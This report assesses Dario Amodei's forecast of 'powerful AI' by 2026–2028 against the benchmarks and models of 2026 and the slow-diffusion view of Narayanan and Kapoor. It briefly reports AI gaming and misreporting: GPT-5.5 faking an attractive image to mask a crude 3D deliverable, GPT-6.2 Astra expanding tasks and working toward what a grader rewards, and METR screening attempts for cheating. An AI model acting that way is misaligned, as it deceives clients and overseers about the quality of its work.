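# How credible is the forecast of a "country of geniuses in a data center", and how does it fit with the slow adoption of AI?

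## What is forecast, by whom and for when

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. Since October 2024 he has argued that AI systems more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, running in millions of copies, could exist within a few years. He and his company have mostly given dates between 2026 and 2028. He calls such a system "powerful AI" and describes it as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have done most to develop a rival view, that AI will change society over decades because people and institutions adopt new technology slowly, however fast it improves.

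These claims are about different events. Amodei predicts when a system with certain abilities will exist, perhaps only inside the laboratory that built it. In the rival view, AI's effects will take decades to show up in how people work, produce and govern. Press accounts often conflate the two.

### How the models are trained

Amodei expects powerful AI to resemble today's large language models, so how companies make these models matters to the forecast. A large language model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, that start out random. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the developer feeds the network trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and has it predict each token from the ones before. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that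 would have made the errors smaller. A network that becomes good at this has learned grammar, many facts and some ability to reason.

The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to a high score. A program can score mathematics and code by checking answers and running tests. Essays and advice have to be scored by human raters or by a second model that imitates them. After training, the model can still learn from the text it is given during a session, but its weights normally stay fixed.

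Both stages use compute, the calculations that specialised chips perform. In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, asked Amodei what the companies are now scaling up. Amodei answered with a hypothesis he had written down in 2017, that clever new methods matter little and results depend on a short list of inputs: the amount of compute, the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that keeps rewarding improvement at any scale, and some engineering that keeps the calculations numerically stable. He added that RL now shows the same regularity that researchers had earlier found in pre-training. Scores on mathematics contests and many other tasks rise log-linearly with training, which means that each tenfold increase adds roughly the same number of points. This makes progress predictable, but each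 equal gain takes about ten times as much training as the last. He roughly estimated that the industry was adding 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and that this figure was tripling every year.

### What "powerful AI" means

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), defined powerful AI by six properties. A system has to have all of them.

1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, among them biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove theorems that nobody has proved, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from nothing.
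2. It can use every channel open to a person who works remotely: text, sound, video, mouse and keyboard, the internet. Through these it can order materials, direct experiments or give instructions to people, and it does so with more skill than the most capable humans in the world.
3. It takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and carries them out by itself, asking for clarification when it needs to, as a good employee would.
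4. It has no body, but it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
5. The computing resources that trained it can afterwards run millions of copies of it, and each copy takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, except where the physical world or other software makes it wait.
6. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate on one, much as people in an organisation do, perhaps with some groups specialised for particular work.

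The second property, outdoing the best humans at everything a remote worker does, may be the most demanding. It leaves very little room for weak spots, unlike being smarter than a laureate in "most" fields. The fifth depends largely on hardware, and Amodei tied it to the size he expected computing clusters to reach by about 2027. None of the six properties concerns use, so a system could have them all before its developer had sold access to anyone.

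### Amodei's dated statements

The 2024 essay contains very little about timing. Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might also take much longer, and he gave no latest date. He then put the question aside, assumed powerful AI would arrive "reasonably soon", and spent the essay on what would follow.

Anthropic went further in March 2025, when it told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" (Anthropic, 2025). The submission opens with the prediction that powerful AI technology "will be built during this Administration", which means before January 2029. On the web page announcing the submission, Anthropic dropped the "could" and wrote "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Both texts list four properties instead of the 2024 essay's six, leaving out the millions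 of fast copies and their ability to collaborate. They also describe abilities "matching or exceeding" those of Nobel laureates, where the essay specified abilities greater than a laureate's. The submission keeps the phrase about a country of geniuses, so Anthropic probably meant to describe the same thing in fewer words, but a system could meet the 2025 definition without meeting the 2024 one.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei repeated the full definition and now put powerful AI as little as one to two years away, "although it could also be considerably further out". He saw a "decent chance" of its arrival within one to two years and a "very strong chance" within the next few. He gave two reasons. Measured abilities had risen smoothly for a decade as developers added compute, and if that continued, which he called uncertain, AI would surpass humans at essentially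 everything within a few years. AI was also writing much of Anthropic's code, which sped up work on its successors. The essay's best-known image, 50 million people more capable than any Nobel laureate appearing somewhere in about 2027, comes from a thought experiment about national security, and he attached no probability to it.

A month later, in the interview with Patel, Amodei put the chance of a country of geniuses within ten years at 90%. He attributed about half of the remaining 10% to shocks that could stall the whole industry, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories, and the other half to the chance that AI fails to master work whose quality is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Later in the interview he gave the ten-year figure as "99%, 95%", so the exact number probably deserves little weight. He also had "a hunch", which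 he called "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take only one to two years, or perhaps one to three. He had "very high conviction" that it would happen within a few years, but gave no probability for this. He was most confident about programming, where he expected models to do all of a software engineer's job, including setting technical direction, in a year or two.

In calendar dates, the statements up to that point come out as follows.

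| Statement | Earliest arrival | Expected by |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2024 | 2026 | no date |
| Anthropic, submission, March 2025 | late 2026 | January 2029 |
| Anthropic, web page, March 2025 | late 2026 | early 2027 |
| Amodei, January 2026 | early 2027 | "the next few" years |
| Patel's interview, February 2026 | early 2027 | early 2028 or early 2029 at even odds; about 2035 at 90% or more |

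Amodei's earliest date has moved back by about a year. In October 2024, *Machines of Loving Grace* gave 2026 as the earliest date, and the start of that year was then about fifteen months away. In January 2026, when that year had already begun, he gave the interval as "1–2 years" and introduced it with "As I wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace*". The change is within the margin he allows himself, since he told Patel that being off by a year or two would not surprise him. But a forecast that stays one to two years away each time he repeats it is hard to test, and the even odds he gave in February 2026 are more useful for testing it than anything he had written before.

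Amodei's later essays in 2026 deal more with the speed of progress than with dates. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* described models that had gone in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) reported that progress had become drastically faster since roughly the summer and called on companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models. One reason, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, was that AI systems had begun to help build their successors, though not yet fully autonomously. Amodei hoped that slowing down would give "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability" (quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). "Critical levels"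 need not mean powerful AI as defined by the six properties, but the remark makes sense only if he thought that dangerous abilities were close. The same newspaper reports his warning that misaligned agents (AI systems acting against their developers' intentions) could do hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage within six to twelve months.

In the September essay, Amodei also asked for a slowdown. In January he had called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable" and had seen room for only a slight moderation. Amodei (2026) then discussed principles for legislation and voluntary steps by Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. If companies or governments do hold capabilities back, powerful AI could arrive late for reasons unrelated to the technical argument, and anyone scoring the forecast would have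 to distinguish a deliberate delay from an error in that argument.

### Paraphrases firmer than the originals

Anthropic's web page of March 2025 attributes its forecast of "late 2026 or early 2027" to *Machines of Loving Grace*. The essay says only that such AI "could come as early as" 2026. It mentions 2027 in its definition, as the projected date for computing clusters large enough to run the copies. Amodei also added 2027 when he recalled the 2024 essay to Patel, saying, "I said we'll get that in 2026, maybe 2027". He immediately called this a hunch, but "we'll get that" is still much stronger than the essay's wording.

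News reports differ in how closely they follow Amodei's forecast. Fortune (2026) kept the hedge in the January essay and wrote that powerful AI "may materialize as soon as the next one to two years". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented the same passage as a "strong belief" that the world will face a country of geniuses within a year or two, which merges Amodei's "decent chance" with his "very strong chance". In 2025 Semafor reported that he expected powerful AI to "reach consumers as early as next year". This changes the event being forecast as well as the confidence, because a system can exist for some time before consumers can use it.

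Whether the forecast fails if 2026 ends without powerful AI depends on the version. The 2024 essay would not be wrong, since it did not say that powerful AI would arrive by a particular date. The forecast on Anthropic's web page runs until early 2027. The one from February 2026 runs until at least early 2028, and because it was only a hunch at even odds, a miss would count only mildly against it.

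### What other laboratory leaders forecast

Other leaders give similar dates, but often for different things. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote in "Research acceleration" (September 2026) that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is a goal for the company's own work, stated without a probability, and it covers only one profession. An AI that did excellent machine-learning research but could not run a biology laboratory would meet this goal without meeting Amodei's definition.

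Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has made a narrower forecast about when an AI system will build its own successor with no human involvement. He estimates the probability at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, according to "Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans..." (The Decoder, May 2026). Amodei had written in January that the same point "may be only 1–2 years away". Read literally, that is slightly earlier than Clark's estimates suggest. For both men, this event matters mainly as a route to powerful AI. Powerful AI could follow soon after, or it could still need abilities that AI research does not supply.

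Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, usually speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI on a par with human abilities. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood has collected several such statements in his online notes. Altman told Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, "We basically know what to go do" to reach AGI, a claim that doesn't include a date. Hassabis predicted that AGI would "start to emerge" between 2030 and 2035, and the head of the Chinese company Baidu thought it more than ten years away. Hassabis's range starts later than Amodei's, even though it appears to be for a lower bar, human-level rather than better-than-Nobel ability. Definitions may explain part of the gap, because AGI has no agreed test and a strict reading of "on a par with human abilities" would rule out a system with any serious weakness.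 The rest looks like real disagreement between two people who both see unreleased models.

Lockwood's notes also show how easily the terms are confused. They describe Amodei as expecting "superintelligence" as early as 2026, but he wrote that powerful AI could come by then. Superintelligence usually means something far beyond human ability.

In September 2026 Altman agreed with Amodei that "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk, the head of xAI, replied to the essay with "Dario is right", as Outlook India reported. Neither reply contains a date, but both suggest that the heads of rival laboratories find the current speed worrying. These people know more than outsiders about the next models, but they also gain when investors believe them. By then Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a possible stock-market listing. In 2024 Amodei wrote that he had said so little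 about AI's benefits partly because he risked looking like a propagandist. Their agreement on short timelines is some evidence, but weaker than the same agreement among people with no financial interest in AI.

### The date of existence and the date of effect

Amodei separates the arrival of powerful AI from its effects more carefully than most of his readers do. In the 2024 essay, he imagines great advances in medicine and other fields in the five to ten years after powerful AI exists. In a footnote to the January 2026 essay, he wrote that many social consequences may come a few years after the technical date. He used this lag to reconcile his prediction that AI would be more capable than everyone in perhaps one to two years with his prediction that it would disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five years. In September 2026, however, he wrote that AI could cure most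 major diseases "in the next 5–10 years", counting from the present. Either he thought that powerful AI was almost there or he was writing more loosely than in 2024.

The delay between powerful AI and the revenue from it affects how much computing capacity Anthropic can safely buy. Data centres take a year or two to build, so the company must predict now how much revenue it will have when they are finished. Amodei told Patel that revenue had been growing tenfold a year and that on a straight extrapolation he could justify buying a trillion dollars of compute a year from the end of 2027. If revenue then came to $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. He was fairly sure of the technology but much less sure whether trillions in revenue would follow one year later, two years later or conceivably five. In the slowest case he found plausible, powerful AI arrives in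 2028, when the industry's revenue is in the low hundreds of billions, and revenue reaches the trillions by 2030.

When Patel raised the idea that powerful AI already exists and slow adoption merely hides it, Amodei rejected it: "I don't believe we're basically at AGI." If a country of geniuses existed, he said, everyone in Washington would know it. On his account, then, AI's economic effects in early 2026 were modest both because models still fell short and because firms were still working out how to use them.

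The 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", by Narayanan and Kapoor, both then at Princeton University, divides the path from laboratory to society into four stages: invention, the discovery of new methods; innovation, the building of products on them; adoption, the decision of a person or firm to use a product; and diffusion, the spread of use through society along with the changes in work and rules that it needs. Each stage has its own speed. Narayanan and Kapoor think the later ones move at the pace of human and institutional change, so fast invention does not bring fast effects. A "normal" technology in their sense can still have large effects, and they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed economies over decades. Amodei accepts that diffusion takes time but expects it to be faster than for any earlier technology. The disagreement between his one to five years and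 their decades would remain even if powerful AI appeared exactly on schedule.

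## How close the AI systems of 2026 come to the definition

By early December 2026, no AI system on sale had all six properties on Amodei's list. The strongest systems, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, most of Google's Gemini 4 family and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, came out within ten days of each other in November. They come closest to the definition in mathematics, programming and speed, but are still furthest from doing everything a remote worker does, and doing it better than the best people.

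OpenAI claimed more for an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. When it released Astra in September, the company said that the model likely marked the onset of AGI, according to *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026). OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This standard is lower because it compares AI with humans in general rather than with Nobel laureates, but Astra's results on paid work, described below, do not meet it.

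### Intellect

The best evidence on whether any system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner comes from mathematics. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, runs a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) called FrontierMath. Its hardest level, Tier 4, launched in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems, of which the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% (rounded to 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*), and QbitAI reported in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" that Epoch had declared the tier saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models. Epoch corrected errors in the benchmark in June 2026 and kept 43 problems in Tier 4, so the two scores come from different sets of problems. Faulty problems may have lowered the early scores somewhat, but they can hardly explain a rise this large.

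Epoch's FrontierMath Erdős set contains 68 open problems, and a run with a fixed budget produced solutions to two of them. This rate is far below 97.6%, but open problems differ from benchmark problems with known answers because nobody can say in advance whether existing methods will solve them. A good mathematician might well solve none of the 68 with a comparable effort. Amodei's definition requires proving theorems that nobody has proved, so the two solutions count in favour of the forecast.

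OpenAI has claimed far more. In "Sharing AI progress in mathematics" (October 2026), it published 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Errors in the reasoning of these proofs are very unlikely, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims and judge whether the result is interesting. OpenAI acknowledges that the results without a Lean proof could contain errors, according to The Next Web's "OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released" (October 2026). Specialists will need a long time to read all the manuscripts. Until they do, the formally checked results are the reliable evidence, and the total mostly shows how much the model can write.

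A dispute in biology shows how hard it can be to assign credit outside mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude ("Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?", The New York Times, September 2026). If the group is right, Claude may have contributed a useful step to a discovery that was already well under way. A laureate's reputation usually rests on more than that, including the choice of a problem that merits years of work.

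Some evidence suggests that this ability extends beyond mathematics and code. In February Amodei told Patel that models were beginning to do PhD-level and professional work, that they had gone past that level only in code, and that the frontier was "a little bit uneven". More results from the sciences had appeared by November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions, found a method for predicting the structure of the protein shells that carry gene therapies into cells. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) gives the method's success rate as 28 shells out of 34. These are Anthropic's claims about its own models. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, provides some independent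 support. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Fable 5.2 first on a set of hard physics problems and GPT-6.2 Astra first on a test of scientific research done at a computer.

The broadest tests show AI improving steadily across many kinds of text-based work but still scoring low on difficult professional tasks. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), researchers at MIT had experienced workers grade AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. They report steady improvement across the board and little sign of sudden jumps in narrow areas, so progress is not confined to mathematics and code, at least among tasks that a language model can attempt. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models on difficult professional tasks in eleven fields, including biology,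 law, finance, chip design and materials science, and the best model scored 12%. GPT-6.2 Astra took the lead after the November releases, but *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) calls it bad at software engineering, usually the models' strongest subject. GDPx was designed so that current models would fail it, and a Nobel laureate in chemistry would also do badly at chip design and law. Still, an AI smarter than laureates in most of these fields ought to score far above 12%.

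The AI systems of 2026 therefore partly meet this property. In mathematics, the best models are at or near the level Amodei describes. In physics and biology, they have produced some results that would please a specialist. None of this evidence concerns the "extremely good novels" that his definition also mentions.

### Everything a remote worker can do

The next property requires a set of channels and a standard of skill in using them. Current models have most of the channels, since they can read a screen, move a mouse, type and browse. Fable 5.2 accepts text and images but produces only text, so it has to operate other software to make sound and video. However, Amodei allows for several models working together.

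The definition requires skill above that of "the most capable humans in the world", and the evidence for this requirement is much weaker. OSWorld 2.0 tests how well a model completes tasks by operating a computer's ordinary programs. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scores 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

The meaning of such a percentage depends on how the testers award points. Full-completion scoring counts a task only if the model meets every requirement, while partial scoring gives some of the points for each requirement met. If every task has ten equally weighted requirements and a model always meets nine, it scores 90% under partial scoring and zero under full-completion scoring. Converting one score into the other requires knowing how the failures are spread across the tasks, so a model with a high partial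 score may have done worse work than another model with a low full-completion score.

Strict scoring can lower results considerably. In a test of reasoning over professional documents, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra met every criterion on only 31% of attempts. Scores also depend on the version of the test. Astra scored 69% on Artificial Analysis' implementation of AutomationBench, which covers business workflows, but 41.4% in the comparison published with Fable 5.2 and reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Anthropic's own figure of 89.3% for Fable 5.2, listed in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), is for OSWorld 2.1, so it does not show that Fable is 17 points better than Astra at using a computer.

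### Whole pieces of paid work

Short computer tasks leave out much of what a remote worker does. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and the data company Scale AI developed a test that comes closer to a remote worker's job, the Remote Labor Index. It consists of 240 real projects from 23 fields of freelance work, which together represent over 6,000 hours of professional labour and are worth more than $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The projects include product designs, floor plans, animated advertisements, data analysis and web applications. The AI receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished work. Human evaluators then compare this with what a paid professional delivered. The headline figure, the automation rate, is the share of projects in which the evaluators judge the AI's version to be at least as good.

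The testers try to get the most out of each model. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the AI gets up to 24 hours per project, a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a budget of $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. A second AI agent reviews each draft as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision, because the agent doing the work tends to overrate it.

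At the launch in October 2025 the best agent managed 2.5%. In July 2026 Fable 5 reached 15.8%. Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026) gives these figures for 10 November:

| Model | Projects at least as good as the professional's |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 17.1% |

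Fable 5.2 succeeded on 99 projects and failed on 141. Its score is nearly twice that of the next-best model. AI agents do best on sound, images such as logos, written reports and data collection. They do worst when many files have to fit together, as in a 3D model of a house that must be right from every side, and they often fail at programming projects too. The programming failures are surprising, because the same models write a lot of code inside AI companies. The reason may be that helping an engineer is different from delivering a finished product to a client.

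Even a score of 100% on the index would not satisfy Amodei's definition. The index compares an AI system's work with work that a client accepted from one freelancer, typically for about $200, not with the work of the most capable person in the field. It also leaves out conversations with clients and projects that run for months.

The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge and found that the judge was far too generous. Even after the researchers adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. In one of these projects, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while the 3D model was crude and malformed. A judge has to open the file in the right program and look around to notice this, which current models do badly. Automated scores for this kind of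 work therefore deserve some suspicion.

Models look much better on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of work products from 44 occupations. Experts compare the AI's document, spreadsheet or presentation with one by an experienced professional and say which they prefer. In an update of the original results, the best model won or tied in roughly 74% of comparisons. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, an internal successor, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Newer models do not always do better. On its own adaptation of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis placed GPT-6 Astra about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which means that evaluators would prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time. Astra took 24 steps per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have stopped too early.

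Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed both benchmarks for Epoch AI and concluded that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained to show that AI could take over a profession from end to end. Someone has already worked out what the client needs, collected the files and written the brief. Winning 74% of comparisons on these tasks therefore does not mean being able to do 74% of a job. The AI systems of 2026 do not meet the standard of skill in Amodei's definition, and on present evidence this is the largest gap of the six.

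### Days of work without supervision

The most impressive examples of AI working for days by itself come from software. One Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to build a prototype operating system from an empty folder. According to Mediasat, the model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents (copies of itself that each did part of the job), which wrote, tested and reviewed code around the clock for eight days. The prototype starts up on a laptop and has a windowed interface, file storage and network drivers, but it is a demonstration that nobody depends on.

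Software that people already use is a harder case, since a mistake can break other programs. In one example, AI worked at length to port Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust, while people supervised. The supervision makes the port weaker evidence for this property than its scale might suggest, because Amodei describes a system that does the work on its own, with a person only answering its questions.

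The length of a task may not be the main obstacle. According to the Center for AI Safety, AI does no worse on Remote Labor Index tasks that took humans longer. In coding, however, longer tasks are harder for AI, which is the assumption behind measurements of time horizons. Knowing what the user wants can be harder. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what it has been asked to do. He adds that it tends to expand its assignment and work towards whatever an AI grader would reward. This is one critic's impression, backed by user feedback that he describes as mostly negative. But a smart employee who behaved like this would soon need a supervisor. Current models partly meet this part of the definition, because they can work for days on software, but people still have to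 set up the work and check it.

### Robots and laboratory equipment

The definition requires only that powerful AI "can control" existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. It doesn't specify how well, and on that reading the property is met. thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic's description of robots under Fable 5.2's control solving a puzzle cube, unscrewing a bottle cap and drawing a picture. The Hindustan Times reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 also designed three electronic devices with the circuit-board company Diode, and all three worked without electrical changes. These results give little indication of how well AI could run a biology programme, because a wet laboratory is harder to work in than a simulation.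 Its materials vary, and a spill ends the experiment.

### Copies and speed

Amodei's fifth property, millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, is partly a matter of arithmetic.

Speed is the easier half of the definition to meet. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports an output speed of 103 tokens per second. At about three quarters of a word per token, that is nearly 80 words a second, some 30 times as fast as a person speaks. An optional fast mode makes output up to 2.5 times as fast. Finishing a task still takes a while, because the model writes out long reasoning first and has to wait for other software. At its highest setting, Fable 5.2 took an average of 44 minutes per task in Artificial Analysis' tests. It meets the speed requirement for writing and code, but probably not for operating ordinary programs.

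The number of copies can be estimated from the total amount of text that AI models process. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) uses data on about two quadrillion tokens from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of models, and estimates that this is 2% of global consumption. The world total is then about 100 quadrillion tokens. Assuming that this is one year's use, AI models process about 3.2 billion tokens per second.

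A copy of Fable 5.2 writes 103 tokens per second, but it reads far more, since an agent rereads the record of its work each time it acts. In Artificial Analysis' tests, the model read about a hundred tokens for each one it wrote, so a copy working without a break would use roughly 10,700 tokens per second. At that rate, 3.2 billion tokens per second would support about 300,000 copies. This result depends heavily on the amount of rereading. If each copy read only ten tokens for each one it wrote, the same total would support about 2.8 million.

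Both numbers are rough, and neither measures what Amodei describes. They are too high in that they cover the whole world's use of all models, many of them much smaller than Fable 5.2, whereas he means copies of a single frontier model on the hardware that trained it. But they are also too low, because they measure actual use rather than what the hardware could do at full load, and because copies that spend time waiting use fewer tokens. "Millions" of copies is therefore not far off, but it is not clear that the number has been reached.

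The figure of 50 million in Amodei's thought experiment about national security is about 170 times the lower estimate of 300,000 copies. If computing capacity tripled every year, as he estimated in February, and nothing else changed, reaching 50 million would take nearly five years. Cheaper and more efficient models would shorten this. Speed also narrows the gap, because 300,000 copies that each write 30 times as fast as a person speaks produce as much text as nine million people talking without a pause. Whether that text is worth as much as the work of nine million experts depends on the other properties in the definition.

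Prices lead to a similar conclusion. Fable 5.2 at its highest setting costs an average of $26.54 per task on Artificial Analysis' index, or about $36 per hour of running time. At that rate, a million copies working all year would cost around $316 billion, and 50 million would cost almost $16 trillion, roughly half of annual US GDP. Anthropic's own costs are presumably lower than its list prices, but they would have to be far lower before anyone could run 50 million copies.

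### Copies that work together

The last property is that the copies can collaborate as people in an organisation do. Besides the operating system, the best example is a formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents rewrote the known proof in Lean. Mediasat reports that they finished in 30 hours, whereas an earlier research version of Claude had needed 11 days. Lean catches any faulty step, so the agents can combine their work without having to assume that the other agents' steps are correct.

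Most organisations have no such checker. In a hospital or a ministry, people have to notice when two departments have understood a decision differently, and neither example tests whether AI systems can do this. There is also a large difference between a thousand copies and a million. AI systems partly meet the requirement for collaboration, at a small scale and in work where a computer can detect most mistakes.

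### Would Washington know?

Amodei told Patel that everyone in Washington would know about a country of geniuses, which can serve as a simpler test than his six properties. By December, officials there had reason to pay attention. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, the National Security Agency and two other federal cybersecurity bodies had issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography, and the government and eight large technology companies were urging a rapid move to encryption that could withstand quantum computers. Mowshowitz treats this as a case of AI gaining abilities nobody had planned for, but wrote that the situation was not yet clear.

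An urgent warning about encryption is a response to one dangerous capability, not a general recognition that millions of minds better than any laureate are at work. People who follow the models closely still disagree about how to describe them. The business professor Ethan Mollick called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", a system far above human level at some things and below it at others. By Amodei's own test, the country of geniuses had not arrived. One weakness of this test is that it can detect powerful AI only after outsiders have seen what it does.

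## Does the measured trend lead there by 2027 or 2028?

Amodei's main argument for early dates, that the smooth rise in measured abilities will soon carry AI past humans, needs three premises:

1. Capability has grown smoothly, at a rate that researchers can measure.
2. It will go on growing at about that rate until 2027 or 2028.
3. What researchers measure, carried far enough, amounts to powerful AI.

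The evidence for smooth growth is good, and the growth will probably continue through 2027, although it depends on spending that cannot keep rising this fast for many years. The third premise is the weakest, because the best-known measurement covers software tasks that a computer can score. A model with a 50% chance of completing a month of such work might still fall well short of Amodei's six properties.

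### How METR estimates a time horizon

Much of the public argument refers to one chart by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do without help. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, calling the chart "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal".

The chart plots each model's time horizon against its release date. METR introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long people typically take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A two-hour horizon indicates how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. Models usually finish several times faster than people do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

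METR (2026) now uses a set of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of the tasks, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and asked them to work as fast as they could. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average on a logarithmic scale that limits the effect of one very slow person. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or the times of people who were checking the task for faults. The model being tested then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for attempts in which it cheated to get its score.

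The last step, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also describes, is to fit a logistic curve. This is an S-shaped curve on which the probability of success, p, falls from nearly 1 for very short tasks to nearly 0 for very long ones:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × log₂(H / t)

Here t is the time a human needs, H is the model's 50% horizon and b is the steepness of the curve. When t equals H, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. For p to be 80%, the left-hand side must be about 1.39, so t must be 1.39/b halvings below H. METR gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes. These are 3.4 halvings apart, so b is about 0.41. On this curve, Opus 4.6 succeeds on 60% of 6-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks, so its success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer.

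A success rate of 50% is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely between them. METR found that on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### Growth so far

The table shows METR's horizons beside the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI calculates this index from many benchmarks by jointly estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability. The ECI figures come from Epoch's "AI capabilities progress has sped up" (undated) and "GPT-6 Astra" (September 2026).

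| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | – | 142.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours | – |
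| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | 167 |

The horizons up to Opus 4.5 date from January 2026. In March METR corrected a mistake in its fit, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

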